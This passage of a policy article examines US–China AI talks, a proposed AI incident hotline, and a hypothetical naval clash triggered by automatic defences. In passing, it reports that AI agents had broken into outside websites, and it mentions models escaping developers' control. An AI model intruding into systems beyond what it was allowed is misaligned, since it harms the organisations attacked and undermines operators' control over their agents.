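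Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agreed with the leaders' general position. He told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Officials who worked through the table above would at least find out whether they disagree. For example, an American might assume that switching on a ship's defences counts as human involvement, while a Chinese officer assumes that someone must approve the shot.

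### Did the November exchange take place?

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in November that the next AI dialogue would take place on the 27th, but no other known source gives that date. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue was scheduled for that month. By 4 December, there was no public report that it had happened. Officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting, but the lack of reports is not good evidence for either.

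Both governments had described what they wanted from it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report. The Chinese aims come from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It drew partly on people involved in the Chinese negotiations and listed three:

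- agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- settle which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it does not
- place the governance of AI in a wider exchange in which China participates fully and more countries are heard.

These plans are fairly compatible, but they mainly cover models that escape their developers' control. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites that summer, and similar break-ins could hit a Chinese hospital or power company. Neither list clearly includes missile defences, drone swarms or targeting software. The consequences for not reporting could also cause disagreement, because Bessent spoke of promptly warning each other and did not mention penalties.

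Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. In Shenzhen they had promised an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". They apparently meant stable relations in general, including trade, and not just the nuclear stability that arms control experts mean by the term. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in mid-November Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Either dispute could leave little time for AI in Miami.

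### How an incident channel would work in a crisis

The governments have not said who would answer the channel, but the invented encounter in the South China Sea can illustrate one way it could work. No channel could help in the 42 seconds between the destroyer's shot and the missile that hits it. But at 14:20 the fleet commanders learn of the exchange, and each side's logs show the other attacking first.

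1. At 14:30 an American duty officer tells a Chinese counterpart that the destroyer fired at a drone it had mistaken for an attacker, and that no further attack is planned.
2. The American fleet switches its other ships' defences to manual and turns them away from Chinese vessels.
3. The Chinese officer passes the message to the commander responsible for the area, who can see on radar that the ships have turned.
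4. The commander holds fire while both sides compare the times in their logs.

The second step matters most. A government planning an attack could claim its first shot was an accident, so the Chinese commander would be foolish to rely on a message alone. Turning the ships away is harder to fake, because it gives up a good position. But it exposes the Americans if the Chinese fire again, and their captains may refuse to switch to manual control minutes after a missile has killed their colleagues.

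The channel could be more useful before a crisis. Each navy could tell the other which kinds of approach its automatic defences treat as an attack. The drone's operators would then know to keep well clear of the destroyer, and the frigate's officers would know that an American launch might have been aimed at a drone. That would reduce the risk of both accidental and inadvertent escalation. But neither navy would want to give exact distances, because the other could use them to get as close as possible without being shot at.

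### Where the channel could fail

Officials can't call about an AI incident until they know that AI was involved. Engineers might need days to work out that the destroyer's software had misread a fall. In the cargo ship case, the Americans would have thought their intelligence was correct until after they boarded.

The official also has to know whether the event counts as an "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the word means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". None of his examples involves a missile. The Huxiu article reported in September that no Chinese office had clearly taken responsibility for the line, and that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious. If the American end is at the Treasury, a warning about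 a ship would have to pass through at least two departments to reach the fleet.

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, US diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, said that the hotline had sometimes "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023 China's minister refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing said he refused because Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

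These were not technical failures. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before their leaders have decided on a position, and they can use silence to show anger. Chinese analysts have also argued that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing. A new line for AI would have the same problem unless Chinese duty officers already had permission to answer it when a crisis began.

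The case for the channel is stronger when the damage is digital and happens more slowly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, says that if AI agents broke into sensitive systems in China, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. Investigators would have hours or days to share what they knew, and the company that ran the agents could supply records. Trade officials might handle this reasonably well.

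### Confidence-building and limits on use

Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks that the dialogue and the channel are best judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret. These measures do not limit weapons, so neither government has to give up an advantage to take part. She thinks formal arms control is unlikely for now because AI has many civilian uses, cheating would be hard to detect, and neither country knows which military uses will matter most.

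Her best evidence comes from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The two governments agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea in 1972 and on nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the US election. So rivals can build such a system gradually and extend it to cover new technologies.

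The precedents suggest that countries will talk, but they are weaker evidence that talking prevents war, because nobody knows what would have happened without the hotline. Lonergan also accepts that a government can easily abandon these measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. She also warns that negotiators may come to treat the talks as the goal. That is a risk here because Trump and Xi can announce another round of dialogue at every summit without agreeing on what counts as an incident.

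Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The record of unanswered calls supports their argument. An officer who has spoken to the same person every month is more likely to answer a call in a crisis. Both sides could also include false alarms in exercises to measure how long an answer takes.

Rules about how each country may use AI would go further. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses in national security. An agreement to keep automatic defences off during peacetime patrols near the other side's ships, for example, could address the danger directly. But each navy would have trouble checking whether the other had complied, because a ship looks the same whether its defences are on manual or automatic.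 Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Verification matters less for a rule that each side would want to follow anyway. Neither side gains from shooting down a drone that has stalled, so both have a reason to exchange warnings even if they cannot inspect each other's software. Verification matters more for a promise not to use drone swarms over Taiwan, because the side that broke it might win the battle.

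The naval talks are therefore a better place than the trade talks to start discussing automatic defences. The two navies already have rules for safe encounters, and officers who know the ships review those rules every year. In Shanghai the navies agreed on topics for their 2027 meeting, but the Chinese announcement does not state whether AI is one of them.
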